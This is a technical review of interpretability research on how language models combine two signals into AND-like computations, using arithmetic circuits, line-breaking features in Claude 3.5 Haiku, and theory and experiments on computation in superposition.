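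The entity cells don't show that a neuron needs every part of a name. In Yona and colleagues' list, "Helen of Troy" shares a neuron with "Troy", and "Atlético de Madrid" with "Madrid", so these neurons evidently respond to the last word even without the others. "Mexico" and "New Mexico" have different neurons, which is consistent with the "New Mexico" neuron also needing "New". A first test of whether that neuron is an AND gate would be to compare its responses to "New Mexico", "New Jersey", "Gulf of Mexico" and an unrelated place name.

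## Combining two quantities in arithmetic and line breaking

Conjunctions are easier to study with numbers than with names, because a researcher can run every combination of two values and see which ones a neuron responds to. In a sum such as "36+59=", attention has to bring both numbers to the equals sign, where the model produces its answer, whereas a surname is already at the position where the model needs it.

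### Three heads that fetch the parts of a sum

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced how four language models do arithmetic, focusing on Llama3-8B. Each prompt, such as "226 − 68 =", had four tokens: two numbers, an operator and an equals sign. To find which components affect the answer, they replaced the output of one attention head or MLP layer at a time with its output on another, randomly chosen arithmetic prompt.

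Most of the MLP layers mattered, but very few heads did. Six heads and the MLPs were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20 heads. With every other head set to its average output, these circuits accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured by the right answer's logit relative to the highest logit.

Three heads serve all four operators, and each attends from the equals sign to a single token. L16H21 (head 21 in layer 16) attends to the first number, L15H13 to the second number and L2H2 to the operator.

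An attention pattern alone doesn't show that the two numbers arrive separately, because the position of the second number could already contain information about the first, and L15H13 could then deliver both. To rule this out, Nikankin and colleagues blocked all earlier attention into the position that each head reads. The circuit worked as well as before, so each head carries information only about its own token.

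If L16H21 and L15H13 are the main routes, the MLP in layer 16 is the first that can read both numbers. This is consistent with the finding that a linear classifier could read the answer accurately only at the last position, and only from layer 16 onwards.

Nikankin and colleagues then patched individual neurons in the MLPs from layer 16 on. Keeping the 200 most important neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, was enough for the circuit to work well. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operator were unique to it. Some neurons may need the operator's signal from L2H2 as well as the two numbers, which would make them three-way conjunctions. However, the comparison only shows which neurons matter for which operator.

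### How to read an operand plot

An operand plot shows how a neuron or feature responds to every pair of numbers. Anthropic researchers ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on 10,000 prompts, from "calc: 0+0=" to "calc: 99+99=", and recorded each feature's activation at the equals sign. Each feature's activations form a 100-by-100 grid. Suppose rows stand for the first number, columns for the second, and brighter cells for stronger responses.

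Any two rows and two columns of a plot meet in four cells, which give the four conditions needed to test for an AND. One plot contains about 24.5 million such tests, and its overall shape summarises them.

| Shape | What the unit responds to | How it combines the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| One horizontal or vertical band | One number within a range | It doesn't |
| Evenly spaced parallel bands | The last digit of one number | It doesn't |
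| Horizontal and vertical bands that cross | A property of either number | Addition if the crossings are twice as bright, OR if they are equally bright |
| A bright corner with a diagonal edge | A sum above some value | One threshold on the sum |
| One diagonal stripe | A sum within a range | Two thresholds on the sum |
| Evenly spaced diagonal stripes | The last digit of the sum | A repeating function of the sum |
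| An isolated block | Each number within its own range | AND |
| A lattice of separate dots | A particular last digit for each number | AND |

Diagonal stripes are the easiest pattern to mistake for a strict AND. Suppose a unit responds to sums from 90 to 99. It is active for 36 + 59 = 95 but not for 36 + 41 = 77, 18 + 59 = 77 or 18 + 41 = 59, so these four cells look like a strict AND. But the unit is also active for 50 + 45 = 95. Its activation depends on both numbers but doesn't require a particular value of either, whereas a unit with an isolated block requires each number to be in a specific range.

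The simplest mechanism, a single ReLU neuron that adds a fixed contribution from each number, can't produce a narrow stripe, just as it can't handle the swapped athletes' names. The unit is active for 36 + 59 and 50 + 45, which both equal 95, but not for the mixed pairs 36 + 45 = 81 and 50 + 59 = 109. If the contributions grow with the numbers, a single ReLU neuron can produce a diagonal edge instead. A gated neuron could produce a stripe if its gate opens for sums above 90 and its linear reading turns negative for sums above 99, but its response to those larger sums would then be negative, not zero.

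### What the arithmetic neurons respond to

Nikankin and colleagues made similar plots for numbers from 0 to 300 and sorted the important neurons into types, which they call heuristics. They assigned 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operator to at least one type. The table classifies these types by the shape each should produce.

| Type | Example in Llama3-8B | Shape | Needs both numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
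| Range of one number | First number from 0 to 50 | Band | No |
| Remainder or digits of one number | Second number ends in 8 | Parallel bands | No |
| Range of the result | Difference from 150 to 180 | Diagonal stripe | Yes, but no particular value of either |
| Remainder or digits of the result | Difference divisible by 8 | Parallel diagonal stripes | Yes, but no particular value of either |
| Identical numbers | Promotes "0" in subtraction | Thin diagonal line | Yes, they must match |
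| Several results, in division only | Results of 4, 5 or 7 | Wedges | Yes, but no particular value of either |

None of these types is an isolated block or a lattice, because none combines a condition on the first number with a separate condition on the second. But a neuron can have two labels. Neuron 1463 in layer 17 has one for first numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and another for second numbers that do the same. Its plot could show either crossing bands or a lattice, which would mean an AND.

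The scoring method makes a strict AND unlikely. For each label, Nikankin and colleagues counted how many prompts fit the condition, took the same number of prompts on which the neuron was most active, and required an overlap of at least 60%. Each condition here covers 20% of prompts, and both hold together on 4%. The expected overlaps for ideal neurons are:

- **Strict AND:** The 4% of prompts that activate the neuron all fit the label. The other 16% have to come from prompts on which it is silent, and only a sixth of those fit. The overlap is about 33%, too low for either label.
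- **Addition:** The 4% come first, followed by prompts that meet just one condition, half of which fit the label. The overlap is 60%, just enough for both labels.

A partial AND remains possible, because a neuron that responds weakly to one condition and much more strongly to both would have activations in the same order across the prompts as a neuron that adds. A strict AND of two such properties would have fallen into the unclassified 9% or under some other label, so we can't tell from the published types how rare such neurons are.

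For the result types, Nikankin and colleagues multiplied the neuron's activation on each prompt by how much its output vector promotes the right answer. A neuron with the same activation on every prompt would pass this test if its output vector promoted the numbers from 150 to 180, because the product would be large only for answers in that range. Their plots show that some neurons' activations do depend on the result, but the label doesn't guarantee it.

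Ablations show that these neurons affect the answer, at least as groups. When Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons of one type to zero, accuracy on prompts that fit the type fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, more than on other prompts. Removing neurons from several types that fit the same prompt reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons that didn't fit it. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage of training they tested.

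They concluded that the models answer by adding many small contributions, each from a simple rule that applies to the prompt. The model's mistakes fit this account. In a comparison of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the prompts with wrong answers matched more heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons added slightly less in total to the right answer's logit. The circuit's final step is therefore mostly additive, even if many of the neurons that feed it depend on both numbers.

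### A lookup feature for 6 and 9

Claude 3.5 Haiku has features with the block and lattice shapes missing from the list of neuron types. In the attribution graph for "calc: 36+59=", one path estimates the size of the sum. It includes a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which leads to features for sums near 92. Another path computes the last digit. It includes a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which leads to features for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95.

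The 6-and-9 feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table. It responds to the digits in either order, so its lattice should have 200 dots, or 2% of the plot. Its description implies that it doesn't activate for 6 + 6 or 9 + 9. If so, a single threshold on fixed contributions from the two numbers can't produce the feature, just as such a threshold can't produce a narrow stripe.

Haiku's graph suggests a way around this, because it contains intermediate features for adding something that ends in a particular digit. Suppose one of these outputs 1 if either number ends in 6, and another outputs 1 if either number ends in 9. Their total is 2 for 6 + 9 and 9 + 6, but 1 for 6 + 6 and 9 + 9, so a threshold between 1 and 2 gives the right answer in all four cases. For this to work, each intermediate feature must still output 1, rather than 2, when both numbers end in its digit, which makes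 it an OR gate.

The same lookup feature is active in texts with no explicit sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* where the model has to predict the year. The volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6-and-9 features with 9-and-9 features, the prediction changed to 1998, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. Suppressing the original features had only a weak direct effect on the output, but it changed the prediction through the features for the sum.

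The plot shows that the feature responds to pairs of digits, and the replacement shows that it affects the answer. Neither these results nor the attribution graph identifies the heads that bring the digits.

### Adding numbers on circles

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing single neurons that read two separately delivered signals. It tests Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than counting around a circle of twelve months.

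The model represents these numbers on several circles at once. On a circle with a period of 10, each unit is a turn of 36°, so 6 is at 216° and 8 is at 288°. Adding the angles gives 504°, the same direction as 144°. That is the position of 4, the last digit of 6 + 8 = 14. Feucht and colleagues found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which together identify the number.

Adding angles requires multiplication. If x and y are the angles of the two numbers, the position of their sum is

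cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

Every term is the product of a value from the first number and a value from the second, so it cannot be replaced by a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. One of Llama's gated neurons can produce part of a term if its gate depends on one number and its linear projection depends on the other.

In questions about weekdays, the number of days and the starting day reach the last position at different depths. When Feucht and colleagues patched that position at layer 15, the patch changed the number of days but not the starting day, and the answer matched the new number 81% of the time. The starting day seems to arrive later, possibly through a head in layer 18. If so, the two signals must come through different heads, though Feucht and colleagues don't name them.

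To find where the model combines the two values, the researchers searched for small sets of directions that carry only one of them. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could change either value separately with more than 95% success in the questions about months, weekdays and hours. Just after it, success at changing the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points, and they could find directions that carry the result.

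They then selected 28 neurons in this MLP, 0.2% of the total, whose output vectors align most closely with the directions for the result of plain addition. Setting all 28 to zero had a large effect in every task:

| Task | Normal accuracy | 28 neurons set to zero | All other neurons in the layer set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers from 1 to 100 | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Months, up to 12 ahead | 81% | 37% | 78% |
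| Weekdays, up to 7 ahead | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours, up to 24 ahead | 93% | 51% | 81% |

In the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one reading for each of the two inputs. When the model works out a time of day, for example, neuron 8887's gate is active if the starting hour is a multiple of 5, which produces horizontal bands on a plot of hours against offsets. Its linear reading is active if the offset is one more than a multiple of 5, which produces vertical bands. Multiplying the two readings leaves bright dots where the bands cross, as for "six hours after 15:00". This is the two-reading AND described earlier for SwiGLU neurons.

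It is less certain whether the neuron computes a strict AND. Readings that follow a circle swing between positive and negative values, so with the right hour and the wrong offset, the response may be negative instead of zero. The neuron then passes on information about both matching and non-matching pairs. Neurons in a group with the same period also each add their own vector, and the direction of the sum gives the result, so no single neuron has to compute a complete conjunction.

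Neuron 1712 looks more like an ordinary AND. It responds when both numbers are even but not when both are odd, although the sum is even in both cases. Its activation is always negative and becomes more negative when it responds, so a search for high activations would miss it. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed this neuron and a partner neuron for odd sums, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

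In plain addition prompts such as "6+8=", by contrast, none of the 28 neurons divides its readings between the two numbers. Both readings respond to both numbers, and the numbers are harder to change separately at this layer. Earlier layers may therefore have started to combine them, which would fit the classifier that could read answers from layer 16 in Llama3-8B. Researchers have thus found neurons with divided readings on different prompts from those for which they have named the two heads.

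The same addition process works for numerals and words. When the researchers copied the result directions from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model usually answered "February". When they copied from questions about months into "6+8=", the model answered with the month question's sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. For "twenty months after October", which the model normally gets wrong, the answer was often the correct sum, 30, so the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

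The evidence that the model uses the circles themselves is weaker. Feucht and colleagues could steer the answer by moving the model's state to a different point on each circle, but had to make the circles ten times their natural size. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a shorter account of the same work, acknowledges that this leaves the explanation incomplete.

The circles and the heuristics describe overlapping parts of the same computation. A neuron that follows a circle with a period of 5 will look like one that checks a remainder after division by 5. Nikankin and colleagues regard these repeating patterns as only part of the mechanism, because other neurons respond to ranges. The 28 neurons are all in one layer, and the ablations left every other layer intact, so the results don't show that these neurons could replace the thousands that matter elsewhere.

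### Estimating the space left on a line

Line breaking also depends on two quantities, the space left on the line and the length of the next word. In text with a fixed line width, a model should start a new line if the next word doesn't fit. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In their main example, lines can hold about 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model predicts a line break.

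Tokens don't come with character counts, so the model has to compute them. Several heads in the first two layers each contribute part of an estimate of the number of characters in the line so far. The model represents this count as a position along a curve in about six dimensions of the residual stream. At each line break, a similar curve represents the width of the line that just ended.

Later heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare the two. The query contains the current count and the key contains the line width. The head's weights rotate one curve relative to the other, so that a count lines up with a slightly larger width. In a simplified version where both curves are circles, the attention score would be proportional to

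cos(θ(width − count − offset))

where θ is the angle per character. The score is highest when the space left equals the offset, whatever the line width. This would be impossible if the model stored each quantity as a single number, because the product of the count and the width is largest when both are large, even if there is plenty of space.

A boundary head therefore needs two signals to match. Earlier counting heads provide the current count, and a partly separate set of earlier heads provides the line width.

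One boundary head can't measure the space left by itself. The first head in one group of three gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters. The others have different offsets, so their outputs change most over other ranges:

| Boundary head | Where its output changes most, in characters left |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0–10 and 15–20 |
| 1 | 10–20 |
| 2 | 5–15 |

Each of the three heads moves the residual stream almost along a straight line, but the sum of their outputs traces a curve in two dimensions, where different amounts of space correspond to evenly spaced points. The model needs several heads for an accurate estimate, but it combines their outputs by addition. A unit that uses the estimate would therefore depend on all three heads without being an AND gate for them.

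### Deciding whether the next word fits

Features that Gurnee and colleagues call break predictors combine the estimate of the space left on the line with the prediction of the next word. In the "aluminum" example, one of these has more influence on the output than any other feature in the attribution graph. Its two largest inputs are a feature that promotes "aluminum" and a feature, activated by a boundary head, that detects the approaching end of the line. The break predictor raises the probability of a line break and lowers that of "aluminum".

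Boundary-detecting features, about a third of the way through the model, respond to the space left on the line regardless of the next word. Break predictors appear later and respond only when the likely next word is too long to fit. Other features respond when the word just fits and make a line break less likely.

A plot of the space left on a line against word length can be read like an operand plot. An ideal break predictor responds wherever the word is longer than the space, so its active region has a diagonal edge where the two are equal. It applies a threshold to the difference between two quantities, so whether it looks like an AND depends on which values a researcher compares. The next table shows its response when the line has either 3 or 12 characters left, with 1 meaning that the word doesn't fit.

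| Condition | Words of 2 or 8 characters | Words of 5 or 14 characters |
|---|---|---|
| 12 left, shorter word | 0 | 0 |
| 3 left, shorter word | 0 | 1 |
| 12 left, longer word | 0 | 1 |
| 3 left, longer word | 1 | 1 |
| Non-linear excess | +1 | −1 |

The same feature is a perfect AND for one pair of words and a perfect OR for the other. In each case, it needs information about both the space and the word to give the right answer every time.

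Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the residual stream about nine tenths of the way through the model's layers, first for each amount of space left and then for each next-word length. The two sets of averages vary along nearly perpendicular directions. If space left is plotted on the horizontal axis and word length on the vertical, every combination has its own point, and the diagonal line where the two are equal separates words that fit from words that don't. In three dimensions, this line becomes a plane.

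If both quantities increased along the same direction, an 8-letter word with 3 characters left and a 3-letter word with 8 characters left would both give a sum of 11, so the model couldn't distinguish the word that doesn't fit from the one that does. With separate directions, a single weighted sum can subtract the space left from the word length, and a threshold on the result can determine whether the word fits. Storing the quantities along one direction with opposite signs would also give the difference, but later components couldn't read each quantity separately.

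The researchers calculated a separating plane from the averages and tested it on real text. It achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance. Some of the errors come from reducing the problem to three dimensions, and others from the model's uncertainty about the next word. A simple threshold could therefore make most of these decisions, but the break-predictor features may not use this particular plane.

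The model also seems to do something simpler than checking whether each possible word fits. If it checked every word, it would move the probability of all words that are too long to the line break and leave the other words in proportion. Gurnee and colleagues compared its predictions at the end of a line with those for the same text without line breaks, and the distributions differed too much to fit this pattern.

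### Changing the count

Several interventions confirm that the counts affect line breaks. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions that carry the character count, prediction errors rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. Removing the directions for the space left on the line had the same effect.

The researchers also replaced the activity representing the count in the "aluminum" example with the average activity for other counts, at the last two tokens and in three neighbouring early layers. Changing only six dimensions was enough to control whether the model predicted a line break. Replacing the estimate of the space left also changed the prediction as expected.

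Inserting certain characters into the text can disrupt the count. In files that record changes to code, "@@" can mark where counting should restart, and some heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to this marker. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line length, it drew these heads' attention and disrupted the line-break prediction. They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had moderate effects, but a few, mainly ones common in code, greatly lowered the probability of a line break from its original 0.79. The strings that drew the most attention away from the previous line break tended to have the largest effects.

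All of these tests change the line-length side of the comparison, and Gurnee and colleagues report no experiment that removes only the next-word signal. The evidence that break predictors depend on that signal comes from the edge in the attribution graph and from the break predictors' activity on text with words of different lengths. Break predictors are also features from a separately learned dictionary, not neurons, so several neurons may jointly compute a single one.

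### Which links researchers have tested

A complete case would require two heads with separate signals and one unit that needs both signals and affects the output. The table shows the evidence for each requirement.

| Link | Arithmetic in Llama | Addition lookup in Haiku | Line breaking in Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate heads carry the signals | Yes for plain sums, with named heads. For dates and times, inferred from the layers where the signals arrive | Heads not identified | About three boundary heads carry the space left. No single head identified for the next word |
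| One unit responds to the combination | Activation plots for neurons, and divided readings in about 17 of them | Operand plot for a learned feature | Activity of a learned feature across lengths and spaces |
| Removing one head's signal changes that unit as an AND predicts | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| The unit affects the output | Ablation of groups of neurons | Replacement of lookup features changed the answer | Interventions on the counts, not on the break predictor alone |

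Neurons whose gate and linear readings respond to different quantities offer the most direct way to test whether separate heads deliver those quantities. For "six hours after 15:00", a researcher could identify the heads that contribute most to neuron 8887's gate and linear readings, then use path patching to replace one head's contribution with its value for a different hour or offset. If the neuron combines two separately delivered signals, changing the hour should mainly affect the gate reading, changing the offset should mainly affect the linear reading, and either change should remove the positive response. Several heads may carry the same number, so the researcher might have to patch them together to change the neuron's response.

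## Computing many conjunctions with few neurons

A model can also compute an AND without any single neuron representing it. One reason to expect this is that there are far more possible pairs of features than neurons. A thousand yes-or-no features form 499,500 pairs, while each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons. Even if one MLP computed only 1% of the pairs, it would have too few neurons for each pair to have its own.

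### Random subsets

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed how pairs can share neurons. They call the task of computing the AND of every pair of inputs Universal AND, and their solution has three steps:

1. Assign each neuron a random subset of the features. Its input weight is 1 for features in the subset and 0 for all others.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1. After ReLU, its output is the number of active features in its subset minus one, so it fires only when at least two are active.
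3. To read the AND of two features, average the outputs of all neurons whose subsets contain both.

If both features are active, each of these neurons outputs at least 1, and so does their average. If one is inactive, a neuron fires only when other active features in its subset bring the count to at least two. This is rare if few features are active at once, and averaging shrinks the false signals that remain.

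Six features, numbered 1 to 6, are enough to work through an example. They form 15 pairs, and these ten neurons, named after the three features each one reads, can cover them all:

123, 124, 135, 146, 156, 236, 245, 256, 345, 346

The subsets here are not random. Every pair appears in exactly two of them, so each AND is the average of two neurons.

| Active features | Neurons that fire | Readout for 1 and 2 | Readout for 1 and 3 | Readout for 3 and 4 |
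|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 123, 124 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3, 4 | 345, 346 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 123, 124, 135, 156, 245, 256 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When features 1 and 2 are active, neuron 123 also raises the readout for 1 and 3 to 0.5. A threshold of 0.75 removes this false signal and gives the right answer for all 15 pairs, as long as no more than two features are active. It can fail when three are active, as in the last row, where neuron 123 fires because of 1 and 2, and neuron 135 fires because of 1 and 5. The readout for 1 and 3 is therefore 1, although 3 is absent. The readouts for 2 and 4 and for 5 and 6 are wrong for the same reason.

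### How many neurons the construction needs

For m features and d neurons, Hänni and colleagues include each feature in each neuron's subset with probability p = (log m)²/√d. Any two features then share about dp² = (log m)⁴ neurons. If only one of the two is active, each unrelated active feature activates a fraction p of those shared neurons. If neither is active, it takes two unrelated active features in the same subset to activate a shared neuron, and a given pair does so for only a fraction p² of them. Adding neurons lowers p and so reduces this interference.

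There is a second source of interference if the inputs are already in superposition, as they probably are in a residual stream. Reading one feature then picks up small errors from the others, and each neuron adds up the errors for its whole subset. Over many layers the errors would grow, so Hänni and colleagues follow each AND layer with a correction layer that rounds values near a whole number. The number of neurons they need depends on the setting:

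| Task | Neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors |
|---|---|
| All pairs, with a separate input for each feature | Does not grow as a power of m |
| All pairs, with inputs in superposition | √m |
| Many layers of ANDs, with m features in each and at most s active | m^(2/3) × s² |

The paper's abstract gives a general figure of m^(2/3) neurons for m features, which would be 100 neurons for 1,000 features. The results assume that m is large, that the features are yes-or-no with few active at once, and that a small error is allowed.

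Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the logarithmic factor in the first row is (log m)⁸, which is about 25 billion for a million features. For 1,000 features it is about 97 million, nearly 200 times the number of pairs, so the proof doesn't guarantee any saving over one neuron per pair, although the actual errors may be smaller than the proof allows for.

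Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. For 100 neurons that is roughly 1,500, far fewer than 499,500. Shi and colleagues explain that the two results concern different tasks. Adler and Shavit's limit applies to a design that must be able to compute any chosen list of ANDs, so its parameters must encode which list was chosen. Universal AND is a single fixed task, and its neuron count doesn't include the weights of the 499,500 readouts.

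In circuits with many layers, Hänni and colleagues' construction fits about d^(3/2) features into a layer of width d, while Adler and Shavit's fits nearly d². *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) links the higher capacity to a threshold after each stage. Shi and colleagues argue that exact readout alone can't explain the difference, because the constructions also differ in the tasks they cover and in how many features can be active.

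### What trained networks do

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a small network on Universal AND. The network typically had 100 inputs, with three active at a time, and 1,000 neurons to compute the ANDs of all 4,950 pairs. A second trained layer read the ANDs from the neurons.

The network learned to share neurons, but every neuron read every input. Each neuron's weights had two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four classes, depending on their weights for those inputs. The table shows each class's response with a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs. The readout adds the responses of the two classes whose weights have the same sign, subtracts those of the two mixed classes and multiplies the result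 by 4.

| Active inputs | Both weights positive | Only first positive | Only second positive | Both weights negative | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Non-linear excess | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.05 | +1 |

No neuron in any of the four classes computes AND on its own. The neurons that respond most strongly to the pair add the two inputs. The conjunction comes from subtracting the mixed neurons, which output zero when their negatively weighted input is active. A researcher who tested the neurons one at a time would find some that add the inputs, some that are inhibited by one of them, and some that respond to neither, even though the layer as a whole computes AND exactly. When other inputs are also active, the individual responses vary, so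 the readout has to average over many neurons.

The network used this dense solution even when it had enough neurons to give each pair its own. Newgas estimates that the variance of the readout's error falls as 1/d in the dense circuit but only about as 1/√d in the sparse construction, because the dense readout averages over more neurons. Training also penalised large weights, which favours spreading a computation across many neurons. Size may also matter, because for 100 features and 1,000 neurons, with base-2 logarithms, the formula for p gives a probability above 1, so the sparse construction doesn't apply.

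Sharing neurons worked only when few inputs were active at once. With ten or more active, especially in narrow layers, some networks added the two inputs instead of computing their conjunction.

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons to detect whether both members of any of eight pairs were active. The network learned something closer to the random subsets. Each pair had a code, a set of neurons with positive weights from both inputs and a negative bias. The code for inputs 3 and 11 had six neurons, and the code for inputs 9 and 13 had four. Neuron 4 was in the codes for four pairs.

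The network also had to reject wrong pairs, such as inputs 3 and 4, which belong to different ANDs. These two share only neurons 0 and 4, so they produce a weaker signal than inputs 3 and 11. Neuron 3, which counts against a "true" answer, offsets the remaining signal. Its weights from inputs 3 and 4 are positive and its weight from input 11 is negative, so it responds much more to the wrong pair than to the right one.

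The network had 16 neurons for eight ANDs, so it did not need to share neurons between them. Adler and colleagues suggest that it did so anyway because there are many more overlapping codes than separate ones, which makes overlapping codes easier to find in training. The codes can also be read from the weights. Matching each input with the other input whose weights were most similar in size recovered nearly every pair when the network had enough training data.

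In harder tests, where each AND had four inputs, sharing neurons didn't let the network compute more ANDs than it had neurons. Errors began at about one AND per neuron in layers of 16, 32 and 64 neurons. At that point, each AND had fewer than about two neurons with positive weights from all four of its inputs. Adler and colleagues note that networks can handle many more ANDs of two inputs.

A third network comes closest to the sparse codes in the theory, although its task isn't an AND. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) describes a network of 50 neurons trained to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. When trained on the usual squared error, the network handled only half the inputs. Training on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, led it to handle all 100 about equally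 well. Each input then used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. Moving one input's activation values onto another input's neurons always made the second input's output the strongest.

| | Functions | Neurons | Neurons per function | Negative input weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newgas | 4,950 ANDs | 1,000 | All | Essential |
| Adler and colleagues | 8 ANDs | 16 | Several | Help reject wrong pairs |
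| Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim | 100 ReLUs | 50 | 5–7 | Small |

All three networks spread each function over several neurons and reuse each neuron for several functions, as the construction does. The number of neurons per function varies with the task and how the network was trained. None of the networks has attention heads, so they show what an MLP could do with two signals after the heads have delivered them.

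### Testing a direction as well as a neuron

Suppose two heads deliver features 1 and 2 to the ten-neuron layer. Neuron 123 passes the four-condition test as a strict AND gate for this pair, but it also passes for features 1 and 3 and for features 2 and 3. Passing the test therefore shows that the neuron needs both signals among the inputs tested, but not that it responds only to that pair.

Ablation can also mislead. Removing neuron 123 halves the readout for 1 and 2. If ten neurons contributed equally to the readout, removing one would lower it only from 1 to 0.9, a change that a researcher studying the model's output could easily miss. In Newgas's dense circuit, a researcher might find no AND neuron to ablate.

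The four-condition test should therefore also cover a readout direction, which is a weighted sum of the layer's neurons. The same path-patching runs can supply the data if they change what the heads send to the whole MLP and record all its neurons. The excess along the direction is the weighted sum of the neurons' excesses. In Newgas's example, this excess is 4 × (0 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 1.

The choice of direction matters because a researcher can find ANDs that the model never uses. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes every pairwise AND readable. Newgas found a similar pattern after freezing the first layer at random values and training only the readout. Finding a direction that separates "both" from the other three conditions is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the AND, particularly if the researcher fits thousands of weights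 to a few prompts.

A better choice is a direction that a later component reads. For a later neuron, each MLP neuron's weight is the dot product of its output vector with the later neuron's input weights. These weights require no fitting, and the weighted sum measures the layer's contribution to the later neuron's pre-activation. The researcher can check the direction's effect on the model's output in the same way as for a single neuron.

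### When individual neurons are enough

Hänni and colleagues expect that networks that use superposition heavily will have few features confined to one or a few neurons. Real models do have some, such as the neuron for Barack Obama in Qwen2.5-7B. Arora and colleagues found further evidence of such features in sparse neuron circuits. In a task that goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small sets of neurons represented the state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

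Some neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things may be more coherent than that. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes Cammarata's proposal that much of this apparent mixing comes from repeated generalisation across related patterns. It cites evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where short descriptions of neurons could predict when they activated strongly.

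A sparse circuit can still use shared neurons. If an AND depends on six neurons, a circuit of 100 neurons can include all six, and the same six could help compute other ANDs on other prompts. The Pythia neurons that respond to "social security" and to many unrelated phrases fit this description.

Evidence from large models for superposition is less direct. A model that computes in superposition has to remove small errors without removing real features, so it should be more sensitive to changes along one feature's direction than along a mixture of two features' directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in six models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They shifted the residual stream in an early layer along directions for concepts such as gender and wealth, and measured how far they could shift it before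 later activations changed substantially.

An exponent summarises the results. It is 2 if mixtures and single directions have the same effect, and higher if the model is more sensitive to the single directions. It was about 2.3 for the concepts and about 2 for random directions. If the model is equally sensitive to two directions, an exponent of 2.3 means that an even mixture of them has to go only about 5% further to have the same effect as either one alone. The result is consistent with error correction, but a model with a separate neuron for each concept might also be especially sensitive to the concept directions.

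A researcher could test which of the two views holds for a particular pair of signals by measuring how much each neuron contributes to the excess along the direction that a later component reads. If one neuron supplies nearly all of the excess and removing it eliminates the conjunction, the single-neuron account is right for that pair. If many neurons each supply a little, they compute the AND as a group. Repeating the measurement with unrelated pairs would show whether the same neurons also contribute to those conjunctions.
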